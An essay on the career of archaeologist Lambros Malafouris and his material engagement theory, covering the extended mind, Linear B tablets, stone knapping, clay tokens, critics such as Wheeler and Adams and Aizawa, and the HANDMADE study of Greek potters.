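# Lambros Malafouris: the career and work of the archaeologist who developed material engagement theory

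## Cambridge: the doctorate and the work with Colin Renfrew, to 2010

Lambros Malafouris is a Greek-British archaeologist, Professor of Cognitive and Anthropological Archaeology at the University of Oxford and a Tutorial Fellow of Hertford College. He is best known for material engagement theory, the view that the mind forms in the interaction of brain, body and things, so that a tool or a clay tablet can be part of a person's thinking. He began developing the theory at Cambridge in the early 2000s as a doctoral student of the archaeologist Colin Renfrew.

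### Cognitive archaeology at Cambridge

Cognitive archaeologists study how people in the past thought, but they cannot question those people or observe their brains. They have to work from the material culture that survives, meaning the objects, tools, buildings and techniques that people make and use. If a site yields stone cubes whose weights are all multiples of one unit, for instance, they can infer that somebody there had an idea of weight and a way of counting it.

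Inferences from archaeological finds to past thinking are fragile. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Minds, Things, and Materiality* (2010), connects this difficulty with the assumption, shared by most of the field, that minds are inside heads. On that assumption, the finds are only things that minds once made or used, and conclusions about the thinking itself are "of an unavoidably hazardous nature".

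Renfrew had been building a programme for the field since he set it out in *Towards an Archaeology of Mind* (1982). A reviewer of Malafouris's first book, *How Things Shape the Mind* (2013), traces the theory's roots to that work. Renfrew later edited *The Ancient Mind* (1994) with Ezra Zubrow and *Cognition and Material Culture* (1998) with Chris Scarre. The subtitle of the 1998 book, *The Archaeology of Symbolic Storage*, comes from the psychologist Merlin Donald's idea that people came to keep part of their memory outside the brain, in marks and monuments and later in writing.

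In 2001 Renfrew introduced the term "material engagement" in essays including "Symbol before Concept". The stone weights illustrate his point that people had to lift heavy things before they could form an abstract idea of weight.

### The extended mind and enactivism

Malafouris brought two ideas from philosophy to this programme. The first is the extended mind, the thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. Wheeler explains it with a long multiplication. Most people cannot do one in their heads, but with pen and paper they can break it into easy steps and write down the intermediate results. Clark and Chalmers argued that if something outside the head contributes to behaviour in the way that a part of the brain might, there is no good reason to count only the part of the brain as mind. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

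Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that inner and outer memory behave too differently to be one kind of thing. People remember paired items better when they invent the link themselves, and a notebook that somebody else filled in gives no such advantage. Wheeler replies that a brain without this quirk would still have a memory, so the quirk cannot be what makes something memory. The reply works, but supporters of the extended mind still need a definition of memory that covers both cases and still explains something.

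Enactivism is the view that cognition is something an organism does in its environment, not the processing of inner representations. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch gave it its best-known statement in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). It draws on a theory of life that Varela had developed earlier with the biologist Humberto Maturana. A living cell is a network of chemical reactions that produces its own membrane, and the membrane holds the network together. Maturana and Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. The process can fail, so the cell's surroundings matter to it, because some changes in them leave the cell intact while others destroy it. Enactivists think meaning began this way, long before brains evolved.

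### The doctorate and the 2004 chapter

Malafouris completed his doctorate in archaeology at Darwin College, Cambridge, in 2005 under Renfrew's supervision, according to Hertford College's profile *Professor Lambros Malafouris*. He had already presented a paper called "Cognition through Matter" at a conference in Dublin in 2001, and another with the subtitle "Towards a Theory of Material Engagement" at Binghamton in New York State in 2003.

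Malafouris first stated this position in print in a chapter, *The Cognitive Basis of Material Engagement* (2004), in a volume that Renfrew edited with Elizabeth DeMarrais and Chris Gosden. He starts from Renfrew's new term, which he thinks archaeologists could use to rethink either what material things are or what cognition is, and he chooses to rethink cognition.

Malafouris complains that archaeologists already agree, in principle, that mind and matter belong together, but still work as if the two were separate. He compares them to people looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who knows they are equal.

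In his view, cognitivism sustains the illusion. This is the doctrine that the mind is a store of inner representations and that thinking consists of computations over them, so that mind relates to brain as a program does to a computer. His archaeological example is Zubrow, who had written that to understand cognition is to ask how humans represent knowledge and what they do with the representation. Zubrow's essay had appeared in *The Ancient Mind*, so Malafouris, still a doctoral student, was arguing against a book that his supervisor had edited.

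Malafouris drew part of his evidence from the history of artificial intelligence. Programs built on the computational model could win at chess, but their makers struggled to get a machine out of a room without hitting the walls. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built small wheeled "turtles" from very simple circuits, with no complex algorithms, and they produced patterns of behaviour that none of their components could account for. Machines can now cross rooms, so the contrast has dated, but Malafouris's point was about people and does not depend on robotics. He argued that a model of abstract problem solving explains little about how people think while they handle things, or how this differs between cultures. He quotes the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who compares cognition to walking, which is an accomplishment of the whole animal and not of a motor inside it.

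Malafouris replaces representation with what he calls "ontological inseparability". He writes that something psychologists have always treated as an outside stimulus, setting off a mechanism in the head, "may be after all a continuous part of the machinery itself". He adds "at least, ex hypothesi", and the caution is appropriate because the chapter argues for a way of looking at the evidence and contains no test that could distinguish a thing that is part of thinking from one that merely influences it.

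### The Linear B tablet

"Linear B as Distributed Cognition", which Malafouris published in 2012, gives the clearest example of what this means for an actual find. Linear B is the script in which the palace officials of Mycenaean Greece wrote an early form of Greek. They cut the signs into small tablets of damp clay, mostly to keep accounts of livestock, goods and workers. "Distributed cognition" is a term associated with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a ship's crew uses charts and instruments to fix the ship's position, a process that no one member carries out alone.

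The scribe shapes the clay, decides what belongs on one tablet and in what order, cuts the signs before the surface dries, and stores the tablet with others in a room of the palace. Later an official finds the tablet there and reads it. Because the tablet keeps the entries fixed side by side, the official can compare them without having to recall any of them. Neither person has to memorize the figures, but they do have to learn how to lay out an entry, how to read one, and where to look. Valenti (2022), in *The Controversial Rise of Skilled Intentionality*, quotes Malafouris's summary of the result: "The Mycenaean simply reads what the Linear B tablet remembers."

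Malafouris rejects the idea that the tablet stores a thought, though the subtitle of Renfrew's 1998 volume had encouraged archaeologists to describe it that way. Storage implies that the thought was complete in the scribe's head and then copied onto the clay, but a total that an official works out from thirty tablets may never have been in anyone's head before. In his notes on the 2013 book's version of the argument, the writing researcher Clay Spinuzzi (2025) picks out the phrase "extended reorganization of the cognitive system", which means that the tablets gave the officials a different task rather than helping them with the old one. He also notes that Malafouris asks how the Mycenaeans were thinking, whereas earlier readers of the tablets had asked what they thought.

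The claim about reorganisation is the stronger part of the case, because anyone who has kept accounts can check it. Malafouris also makes the much larger claim that material culture is "potentially co-extensive and consubstantial with mind". Wheeler uses the same tablets to show how little this larger claim may require. For a supporter of the extended mind, he writes, information ready for retrieval could be in a Linear B tablet just as well as in a Mycenaean brain. On that account, wax or papyrus would have served as well as clay. Malafouris needs the properties of clay itself to matter. It would help his case, for example, that clay takes a mark only while it is damp and that a small tablet forces a short entry.

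### The Sapient Mind and neuroarchaeology

After his doctorate, Malafouris stayed at Cambridge in a research post at the McDonald Institute for Archaeological Research. The post took its name from the Balzan Prize, which Renfrew had won in 2004. Hertford College gives his title as "Balzan Research Fellow in Cognitive Archaeology", while the University of Edinburgh, in *Dr Lambros Malafouris*, gives it as "Research Associate" and dates the post to 2005–2008.

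In 2007 Malafouris organised a conference at Cambridge with Renfrew and the neuroscientist Chris Frith, called "The Sapient Mind: Archaeology Meets Neuroscience". The papers were published in 2008 as a theme issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* and in 2009 as a book. Renfrew presented the neuroscientists with a puzzle he called the sapient paradox. People with bodies and brains like ours had existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone settled in villages or farmed, so a change in the brain's inherited design cannot easily explain why life changed so much when it did. Malafouris answered that the brain a person is born with is only a starting point. He dedicated *People Are STRANGE* (2026) to Renfrew's memory. In its acknowledgements he traces the book's main idea, about how self-consciousness arises, to papers he gave at this conference and at another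 in Berlin in 2009.

In 2008 Malafouris and Renfrew introduced a set of papers in the *Cambridge Archaeological Journal* as "steps to a 'neuroarchaeology' of mind", their proposed name for archaeology that draws on neuroscience. For Malafouris, its central idea is metaplasticity, which means that the changeable brain and the changeable material world shape each other over time. His own paper in the journal took up an old philosophical example, the blind man's stick. A blind man who has learned to use a stick feels the pavement at its tip and no longer attends to the stick in his hand. Valenti traces the example back through Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Michael Polanyi to Gregory Bateson, who asked where the blind man's self begins. Malafouris applied the question to archaeology and concluded that objects people use in this way are integral parts of human cognitive architecture.

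Neuroarchaeologists cannot examine ancient brains, because brains do not survive. They can scan living volunteers who are learning to make stone tools and see what changes, but those volunteers grew up with writing, schooling and metal tools. If Malafouris is right that things reshape brains, modern brains are a doubtful guide to ancient ones, which weakens the best evidence that neuroscience could provide for his theory.

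Asked about combining disciplines in 2009, for ScienceBlogs' *Connecting the Dots*, Malafouris distinguished "soft" cross-disciplinary research, in which people combine their perspectives without changing their assumptions, from a "hard" kind, in which each researcher learns enough about the other fields to navigate them. He thought the soft kind was fashionable and of little value.

### *The Cognitive Life of Things*

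The fullest product of the partnership was *The Cognitive Life of Things* (2010). The McDonald Institute published it in the same monograph series as the volume on symbolic storage, which had appeared twelve years earlier. The book had been in preparation for some years, since Wheeler's draft lists a 2007 book by Evan Thompson as forthcoming. The draft also names Renfrew as first editor, but the published book names Malafouris first.

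As co-editor, Renfrew contributed the concept of material engagement, a long-running programme and enough standing in archaeology to bring neuroscientists and philosophers to Cambridge. Malafouris, his student, contributed the philosophy of mind and a more radical reading of Renfrew's term. Renfrew had asked how handling things gives rise to concepts, and Malafouris extended the question to whether the things were part of the mind that had those concepts.

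The editors called their introduction "Archaeology, Material Engagement and the Extended Mind", and the volume's subtitle, *Recasting the Boundaries of the Mind*, gives its aim. According to the publisher's description, things "lead cognitive lives, working subtly in our minds", and the contributors, who included Clark, all claim that the mind extends beyond the individual into the world of artefacts and that nobody can understand how human intelligence developed without recognising this. Archaeology had much to gain from this view. As Wheeler explains, if past thinking was partly made up of objects, then a museum case may contain pieces of minds that no longer work, and archaeologists can study them directly.

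#### The knapper's intention

Malafouris's own chapter, "Knapping Intentions and the Marks of the Mental", is about making stone tools. A knapper uses a hammer to strike flakes off a core of flint or similar stone. Some of the most discussed stone tools are Acheulean handaxes, teardrop-shaped tools worked on both faces, which early humans made for more than a million years. The usual account is that the knapper had the shape in mind and imposed it on the stone, so a handaxe is evidence of a mental picture.

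The philosopher John Searle distinguished a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which exists only in the doing. Deciding in the morning to make an axe is an example of the first, and adjusting one's grip while making it is an example of the second. Few would deny that the knapper has both, but Malafouris is interested in what the second consists of. Each blow leaves a new ridge or edge angle on the core, which determines where the next blow can usefully fall. The knapper therefore does not decide alone where to strike or how hard. Malafouris concludes, in a sentence quoted by Valenti, that the "flaking intention is constituted, at least partially, by the stone itself".

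This argument combines two claims. The first, that the knapper's intentions take shape during the knapping, is persuasive, because no knapper can foresee every flaw in a stone, and a plan that ignored how the last flake came off would ruin the tool. The second, that the stone is part of the intention, does not follow from the first. A driver steers by the bends in the road and corrects at every moment, but hardly anyone would call the road part of the driver's intention. Malafouris would answer that the driver example assumes in advance where intentions are. That may be so, but then the knapper example cannot establish where they are either.

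Valenti argues that the symmetry of handaxes is a difficulty for Malafouris's view that the stone does much to form the knapper's intention. The objection is part of a partial criticism that draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson. Many handaxes are more regular than their use seems to require, and makers arrived at similar outlines from cores of very different shapes. If the stone did so much to form the intention, different stones might be expected to lead to more varied tools. A maker who keeps to one outline through dozens of blows seems to be looking ahead to a shape that is not yet in the stone. The maker need not have had a finished blueprint, since a habit learned from other knappers could produce the same regularity. But the regularity does suggest that a single blow is too short an action from which to judge what the knapper had in mind.

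Malafouris returned to the problem in *How does thinking relate to tool making?* (2021), where he still opposed the idea that the mind is confined to the brain and uses the body to carry out its plans. He later used the same material to argue that toolmaking helped produce self-awareness.

#### Wheeler's dissent

Wheeler was invited to write on the boundaries of the mind, and he argued that Malafouris was trying to hold two incompatible views. He added that many others were doing the same, and that he was criticizing them more than Malafouris.

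His argument begins with the extended mind's dependence on functionalism, the idea that a mental state is defined by what it does and can exist in different materials. Philosophers first used this idea to allow that robots or Martians might have minds. If the material inside the skin does not matter so long as it plays the right role, then material outside the skin can play that role too. But the material then counts only as a means of performing the role.

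Wheeler's example is the paper strips that air traffic controllers use to keep track of flights. Controllers hold a strip in the hand as a reminder, or slide it to one side to mark two aircraft that may come into conflict. Several attempts to replace the strips with computers may have failed because designers copied the printed information and ignored how controllers handled the strips. Wheeler argues that even here the strips count as part of the controller's mind because of the role they play, such as reminding, and that anything else that played the same role would count equally.

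Malafouris wanted more than this. In 2004 he had described a potter who perceives the form of a vessel at the fingertips, in the tension between the turning wheel and the wet clay, and had proposed to speak of "cognition enacted at the potter's wheel". His use of "enacted" led him to Varela and autopoiesis, and Wheeler objects to this step. If thinking is the same as living, or if only living systems can think, then every thinking system is alive. A potter, a wheel and some clay do not together form a living system. Wheeler therefore concludes that the thinking system must stop where the organism stops, and that "enacted minds are not extended minds".

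Wheeler considers a way out through later work by Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argued that self-production alone is not enough for cognition and that an organism must also monitor how it is doing and adjust. This does not help, because whatever does the monitoring and adjusting is still an organism. An enactivist could give up the link between thinking and living altogether. Wheeler leaves that possibility open but warns that enactivism would then lose much of what made it distinctive.

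The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that organisms end at the skin, which Wheeler calls highly plausible and does not defend at length. His closing point does not need that premise and is harder to answer. Even if the feel of the clay shapes the potter's whole experience, it is still uncertain whether the clay is part of the potter's mind or something outside it that helps to cause the experience. The same doubt applies to the stone and the clay tablet.

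Bietti (2011) reviewed the volume in nine pages in *Pragmatics and Cognition*, a journal that covers linguistics and cognitive science, and Gibson (2011) reviewed it briefly in the *Journal of Anthropological Research*. Malafouris had moved from Cambridge to Oxford in 2010 for a fellowship in creativity, cognition and material culture at Keble College.

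## Keble College and How Things Shape the Mind, 2010 to 2018

At Keble, Malafouris was Johnson Research Fellow and also held a research fellowship at Oxford's Institute of Archaeology. According to Hertford College, he taught archaeology, anthropology and human evolution at Keble. In 2013 MIT Press published his *How Things Shape the Mind*, which combined the arguments of his Cambridge papers into a single theory.

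In the book, Malafouris argues against archaeologists and psychologists who explain new kinds of artefact by an earlier change in the brain. They think cave painting began after people evolved the ability to hold a picture of an animal in mind, which painters then copied onto the wall. Duilio Garofoli, a cognitive archaeologist at Tübingen, summarises Malafouris's alternative in a review for *The Journal of Mind and Behavior*: somebody painted a curved line, people saw the back of an animal in it, and from marks like this they learned what a picture was.

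Most reviewers admired the book, with some reservations. In *American Antiquity*, Stephen Lycett called it challenging and thought Malafouris meant it to be. The reviewer for *Choice* described it as a "noble, if possibly premature" attempt to apply philosophy and cognitive science to what craftsmen already feel about their work. Garofoli thought it groundbreaking but raised the most detailed objections.

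### The blind man's stick

Malafouris begins the book with the blind man's stick and returns to it in the epilogue. He uses it to argue that things can be part of thinking and not only aids to it. Practice changes the blind man's brain and habits so that he feels the pavement at the stick's tip, but the skill works only with the stick in hand. Malafouris concludes that the man and the stick perceive together, so anyone who studied the brain alone would miss part of the process. He had already applied this reasoning in *Beads for a plastic mind* (2008) to the shell beads of Blombos Cave in South Africa, which are about 75,000 years old. Beads are a harder case because they do not guide anyone's movements.

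The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that arguments of this kind commit what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that a thing is part of thinking because it affects thinking. They give the example of an air conditioner, in which the refrigerant evaporates inside a coil. The coil is connected to a compressor and to ducts, but the evaporation does not extend into the ducts. Adams and Aizawa also argue that a process counts as thinking only if it involves states that carry meaning in their own right, unlike marks on paper, which mean something only because people have agreed that they do. A stick does not meet this condition, however skilfully its owner uses it.

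Malafouris gave the objection its own section in *How Things Shape the Mind*, and he has continued to argue against the assumption behind it. In *Mind and material engagement* (2018), he says he can find hardly any reason "besides convention" for confining the mind to the brain. He takes from Edwin Hutchins the rule that researchers should not fix the boundaries of a cognitive process in advance. A boundary between the man and the stick is in the wrong place if it leaves his walking unexplained.

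This is good advice for planning research, but it does not answer the objection. An ecologist has to study foxes and rabbits together to explain the numbers of either, but that does not make rabbits parts of foxes. Malafouris has a stronger reply to the test that Adams and Aizawa propose. He denies that thinking consists of inner states with meanings, so in his view the test assumes the point in dispute.

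He later came closer to meeting the objection on its own terms. Malafouris and Koukouti (2022), in *Where the touching is touched*, distinguish an interaction, in which potter and clay are only causally coupled, from a "transaction", which develops as the potter's touch becomes more skilled and attentive. They accept, then, that coupling is not enough, and they name something that must be added. An observer could look for that difference, but it is a difference in how the potter perceives, so Adams and Aizawa could reply that it belongs to the potter alone.

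### Clay tokens

Malafouris's second hypothesis is that some material signs, which he calls enactive signs, bring an idea about. Words stand for things by convention, as "sheep" stands for an animal, and he thinks archaeologists have wrongly treated objects the same way, as if each stood for an idea that somebody already had. His main example of an enactive sign is a type of small clay token that people made in Mesopotamia and neighbouring regions from roughly 8000 BCE. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat interpreted the tokens as counters for goods and traced the origins of writing to them. Spinuzzi uses this case to introduce the whole book.

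A herder can keep track of sheep without counting or using number words by putting one token in a pouch for every sheep that leaves the pen and taking one out for every sheep that returns. A token left in the pouch in the evening means a missing sheep. People can recognise three or four things at a glance, but without counting they can only estimate larger quantities. A quantity of seven is hard to make out in a moving flock, but seven tokens can be held in the hand, laid in a row, divided, or matched against seven jars of oil. Malafouris claims that exact numbers came out of this handling. At first the tokens could not have represented numbers, because nobody yet had the idea of a number.

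Malafouris has proposed that children learn arithmetic in a similar way, using counters or their fingers. Garofoli connects this proposal with a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen that arithmetic reuses a brain region with an older role in judging quantities. Matching tokens to sheep one by one is simpler than counting them, so the account of the tokens is not circular. It would fail to explain where numbers began if people had exact numbers before they had tokens.

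### The potter's wheel

Before he left Cambridge, Malafouris had argued for his third hypothesis, material agency, in *At the Potter's Wheel*, a chapter in *Material Agency* (2008), which he edited with the archaeologist Carl Knappett. The chapter starts with a potter centring a lump of clay. The potter's fingers adjust their pressure from moment to moment, and potters who are asked how they decide how hard to grip usually have little to say. But when asked who made the pot, they answer without hesitation that they did. Malafouris thinks this answer is too quick. He cites Gregory Bateson's example of a man felling a tree, who corrects each stroke of the axe according to the cut left by the last one, and then says "I cut down the tree" as if the tree and the axe had contributed nothing.

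Malafouris uses the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet's experiments to argue that agency is less closely tied to conscious decision. Libet recorded brain activity that began about 550 milliseconds before a voluntary movement, but his subjects became aware of intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Malafouris infers that the conscious decision does not start the act, but he does not think the brain does either. He says that agency arises in the activity that joins a potter's brain and hands with the wheel and clay. Sometimes the potter steers the clay, and sometimes the movement seems to happen to the potter. He therefore replaces the question "What is an agent?" with "When is an agent?"

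Libet's results support Malafouris's argument less than he suggests. The subjects flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, with no material to work on. The experiments are therefore at most evidence that an action starts in the brain rather than in conscious will, and they don't support locating its start in the clay.

Enactivists share much of Malafouris's outlook but have their own reason to resist attributing agency to things. Ezequiel Di Paolo and others reserve the word "agent" for systems that sustain themselves, act on their surroundings and can succeed or fail by standards of their own. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent by this definition, but clay is not, because nothing is at stake for it. In 2023 Di Paolo, Diego Lawler and Andrés Vaccari published an enactive account of making things with the subtitle "Beyond Material Agency".

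Malafouris and Gosden (2020), in *Mind, Time, and Material Engagement*, reply that they never meant to make things look like people, and that objects are active "in the manner of objects", by drawing out and channelling people's responses. They reject the anthropologist Alfred Gell's suggestion that objects have a secondary agency derived from people, because they think it turns things back into passive instruments. They ask for "isonomy" between people and things, meaning that researchers should not give either side priority when explaining how humans came to be as they are.

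The reply makes material agency easier to accept, but mostly by weakening the claim. In 2008 Malafouris had called potter and clay "equal partners" in a dance, even if one of them might lead at times. If the clay is active only in the sense that its properties affect what the potter does, no potter would disagree, and "agency" is a strong word for it. In his own example, a pot cracks because the clay was too porous. Malafouris is right that the potter did not cause the crack alone, but agency usually includes the ability to regret a choice and choose differently next time, which only the potter has.

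### Metaplasticity and its limits

Metaplasticity, the process by which changeable brains and things shape each other, is the part of the theory that is easiest to test by experiment. If Malafouris is right, practice with a tool should alter users' brains and enable them to do things that nobody taught them, including making new tools, which should alter brains again. The theory also implies that two populations with the same biological inheritance could come to think differently because they grew up with different things.

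His experimental evidence includes work with macaques by Atsushi Iriki and colleagues. The monkeys took two weeks to learn to pull in food with a rake. They then used one rake, without further training, to fetch a longer one that would reach the food. Connections in their parietal cortex, which combines touch and sight with information about the body's position, also changed. In people, learning to read changes a part of the brain that recognises objects. Both findings support the first steps of the prediction, which take place within one lifetime.

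Garofoli accepts this evidence but doubts that plasticity can replace biological evolution. He illustrates the limits of plasticity with an experiment in which he took part. Capuchin monkeys needed several thousand trials at a touch screen to learn to match identical figures. Only one monkey then managed to match pairs by relation, putting a pair of identical figures with another pair of identical figures. Garofoli calls the assumption that the right experience could remove such limits the "limitless plasticity" fallacy. He directs this criticism less at Malafouris himself than at archaeologists who might use the theory to argue that early humans needed no new brain structures.

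Things may have gradually reorganised brains that were already capable of modern thought, or life with things may have favoured people with different brains, so that natural selection caused much of the change. Garofoli calls the second process hyperplasticity and points out that the same artefacts fit both explanations. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* (2022) gives some weight to selection, suggesting that a growing capacity to integrate tools into the brain's model of the body may itself have been a key adaptation of the human genus.

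Malafouris and Gosden do not deny that "a fair amount of genetically guided structure exists", but they think it matters only in combination with how people develop in a particular material world, and that the division between innate and learned abilities is false. They therefore do not believe in limitless plasticity, but their position does not help an archaeologist decide between the two histories. Garofoli proposes asking whether the necessary brain regions are likely to have existed before the artefacts appeared, and whether the dates fit one population replacing another. These tests are indirect, but they could count against one history or the other.

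The claim that things are literally parts of minds is harder still to test. *A computational approach to selective attention in embodied approaches to cognitive archaeology* (2024) distinguishes between the idea that the mind's functions result in many ways from engagement with material culture and the stronger idea that the mind includes some of the environment. Finds can provide evidence about the weaker idea, for instance if a counting device is older than any sign of exact numbers. It is difficult to imagine a find that would settle the stronger one, because both sides would expect the same objects. Malafouris's rivals have a similar problem. As *From fossils to mind* (2023) points out, neither behaviour nor cognition fossilises, so archaeologists who place ancient thinking inside the head also have to infer it. Malafouris responded in part by turning to makers he could watch, and in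 2018 he won funding to study potters in Greece.

### Process archaeology, *Homo faber* and counting

After the book, Malafouris came to describe mind less as a thing with unusual boundaries and more as an activity. From 2014 he used the word "thinging" for thinking with and through things, rather than about them in their absence. Martin Heidegger had used the same word for the way a thing gathers its surroundings together. Malafouris's example is a line drawn with a pen. When the pen has stopped but still touches the paper, the line is at once a gesture, an object and a trace, and he thinks calling it a copy of an earlier mental line leaves most of this out.

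He and Chris Gosden, an archaeologist at Oxford, turned this into a programme for the discipline in "Process Archaeology" (2015). They want archaeologists to study how people and things come to be what they are, over the seconds of an action, the years of learning a skill and the millennia of evolution. A style of pottery, for example, outlasts any one potter, and each apprentice has to train their hands and eyes to fit it. Archaeologists could adopt this programme without believing that objects are parts of minds, so it may be more useful to them than the theory it came from.

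The American philosopher Don Ihde had founded postphenomenology, an approach to how technologies alter people's experience, and had worked mostly on modern devices. He and Malafouris revived the old name *Homo faber*, "man the maker", in their introduction to a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology*, which appeared in print in 2019. Other animals make and use tools, and stone tools 3.3 million years old are probably earlier than the human genus. Ihde and Malafouris (2018), in *Homo faber Revisited*, therefore base the name on how made things affect their makers. Humans are *Homo faber*, they write, "not just because we make things but also because we are made by them". They conclude that there is no core of humanity that technology could either enhance or threaten. They add that other tool-using animals "do not become by making". That contrast is hard to reconcile with the macaques, whose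 brains changed after two weeks with a rake, unless making a tool affects an animal in a way that using one does not. They do not present an experiment that separates the effects of making and using tools.

Malafouris also spread the theory through his students. His Oxford staff page lists doctoral theses on body ornaments, canoe building, hospices and primate tools. Several students contributed to a special issue on material engagement that he edited for *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2019. Karenleigh Overmann, whom he supervised with Gosden, completed a thesis in 2016 on the counting technologies of the ancient Near East and published it as *The Material Origin of Numbers* (2019). She added more than 2,300 entries to Schmandt-Besserat's catalogue of tokens.

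Overmann both corrects and extends the token example. She places fingers and tallies before tokens, and written numerals after them, so tokens developed numbers that people already had in a simpler form. Each device allowed something that the previous one did not. Marks on a tally last, unlike raised fingers, but only tokens can be moved around and regrouped. *The prehistory of number*, a research summary on an Oxford website, treats such devices as part of numerical thinking "beyond mere causal linkage", a step that Adams and Aizawa reject. Overmann's historical argument does not depend on that step. If devices shape numbers, societies that count with different things should have number systems with different features, a prediction that can be checked. The Hawaiian word for twenty, *iwakalua*, means "nine and two", and Overmann traces this puzzling form to a Polynesian practice of counting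 things by sorting them.

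## HANDMADE: studying creativity with potters in Greece, 2018 to 2025

Malafouris had used the potter at the wheel as an example since 2004. In 2018 the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, gave him a Consolidator Grant (no. 771997) to study potters at length. The project, "HANDMADE: Understanding Creative Gesture in Pottery Making", was based at Oxford's Institute of Archaeology. The University of Oxford's *About the project* page gives its dates as 2018 to 2023, but the team's last official report, on the *Handmade* page of CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, runs to 31 January 2025.

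The HANDMADE team set out to learn how people create things by hand. They thought that researchers knew a good deal about hands and about finished objects, but little about what happens in between. They hypothesized that making pottery is itself a form of thinking with and through clay, so the creative part happens during the throwing and shaping rather than beforehand.

According to the University of Oxford's *HANDMADE* page, Maria Danae Koukouti, who wrote several papers with Malafouris, was the project's research assistant and administrator, and Antonis Iliopoulos was its postdoctoral fellow. The photographer Rory Carnegie and the artist Miranda Creswell made images in the workshops. The four doctoral students included Paul March, an artist who works in clay, and Catherine O'Brien, who interviewed potters in Britain.

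### In the workshops

The team worked in more than thirty workshops, from Thessaloniki in the north to Crete in the south. Many were on Aegean islands such as Sifnos, Lesbos, Chios and Samos. The researchers' basic method was participant observation, which means spending long periods with the people they study and joining in what they do.

They chose the workshops to compare regions and to compare hand-building with throwing on the wheel. A hand-builder makes many small movements and can usually repair a mistake by adding or removing clay. On a spinning wheel, a second's pressure in the wrong place can change the whole pot. If materials and tools shape thinking, the two techniques ought to involve different kinds of thinking. But the two main papers from the Greek fieldwork take their examples mostly from the wheel and do not compare the techniques.

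The potters also helped interpret what the team recorded. Skilled potters pay attention to the pot rather than to how their hands are making it, and when asked how they work, they tend to recite general rules. The team wanted them to describe particular movements, and they needed something to look at to do that.

### Perspectival Kinaesthetic Imaging

*Perspectival kinaesthetic imaging* (Malafouris, Carnegie and colleagues, 2023) describes the method the team developed for this purpose. "Kinaesthetic" refers to the feeling of movement, and "perspectival" to the use of several viewpoints on the same event.

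The team begins by using four media to record a potter at work. Most of the video cameras move with the potter, but a few stay trained on one part of the potter's body. Carnegie used a slow shutter speed for some photographs so that many moments blurred into one image. Creswell made more than 200 sketches of the potters' hands as they worked. Her drawings were meant less to illustrate the work than to make the observer look harder.

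The fourth medium is mobile eye-tracking. The potter wears a device that films from the potter's point of view and marks where the gaze rests. The team first tried it in February 2019 at March's workshop in Geneva, with the psychologists Wendy Ross and Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau, according to the University of Oxford's *News and Events* page. The picture shifts whenever the wearer's head moves, which makes automatic measurement difficult. But potters look so steadily at their work that the team could transfer their gaze onto a single still image. Numbered points on the image show the order in which the potter looked at each spot, and a heat map is red where the gaze concentrated.

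The researchers then compare the different records of the same episode and pick out "events of interest". These are mostly movements between the stages that a pottery manual would name, when the potter is changing from one grip to another. The researchers follow no fixed rules for what to record or select, and they may drop an event later if another looks more revealing.

Finally, the team shows the potters the photographs and edited film and interviews them about what they see. The potters correct misunderstandings, point out what the researchers missed and sometimes help to choose the images. The eye-tracking film shows them how their looking and touching fit together in time, which they cannot notice while they work. In response to their comments, the researchers go back to the recordings for more images.

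Malafouris and colleagues compare their method, which tracks thinking through the movement of bodies and materials, to functional brain imaging, which tracks it through changes in blood flow. This makes their method sound more rigorous than it is. Brain imagers normally compare activity in one task with activity in another, and a second laboratory can repeat the experiment. Malafouris's team decides what matters as it goes along, so another team in the same workshop might pick out different events. The method is better suited to suggesting ideas about making than to deciding between them. In the original plan on CORDIS, the researchers promised to "measure" how potters use their hands as well as describe it, but the 2023 paper gives examples and general propositions, with no counts or timings of gestures.

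### Centring the clay

Malafouris and Koukouti follow centring most closely, which potters regard as both the most basic technique of throwing and one of the hardest. The potter, in front of the wheel or beside it, presses the spinning lump of clay between both hands until it turns without wobbling. If the lump stays off centre, everything that follows becomes harder. Each movement runs into the next without a break, although their photographs of two potters from Sifnos, K. Depastas and A. Atsonios, seem to show a series of steps. Eye-tracking images of throwing show that the potter's gaze and hand stay on different parts of the clay.

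Malafouris and Koukouti prefer to describe centring as a process that brings the potter, the clay and the wheel into line with one another, and they consider it misleading to say that the potter centres the clay. They contrast this with a description in which the potter's brain takes in information about the clay, checks it against a prediction, sends commands to the hands, and sends a correction when the clay does not behave as expected. They think this second description breaks a continuous activity into separate moments and assumes that potter and clay are already distinct when the work begins.

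Their observations do not favour either description. A brain that kept predicting and correcting would also produce smooth, overlapping movements, and it would benefit from directing the eye to a different place from the hand. Malafouris and Koukouti admit that their version of the brain-based account is oversimplified. To choose between the two descriptions, researchers would need a situation in which they predict different behaviour, and the paper does not propose one.

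The account of touch is more rewarding as a description of skill. Beginners have to pay deliberate attention to the clay, but with years of practice a potter becomes absorbed in the work and notices possibilities that a beginner would miss. Malafouris and Koukouti call this state "haptic attentive unity" ("haptic" means relating to touch). The potter feels the clay but also feels through it, as if through a glove, and senses the shape that the pot could take. In July 2021, one potter described to them touching the clay at the start in order to see, and stepping back at the end to look in order to touch.

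They then claim that the clay actually touches the potter. They expect readers to resist this, and argue for it partly by analogy with the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. Mauss asked what obliges someone who receives a gift to give something back. In their analogy, the potter gives attention and the clay returns form. Clay certainly presses back on the hand, and a potter's experience may well resemble an exchange. But Mauss was explaining an obligation, which clay doesn't have, so the analogy describes how the work feels to the potter without showing that the clay perceives anything.

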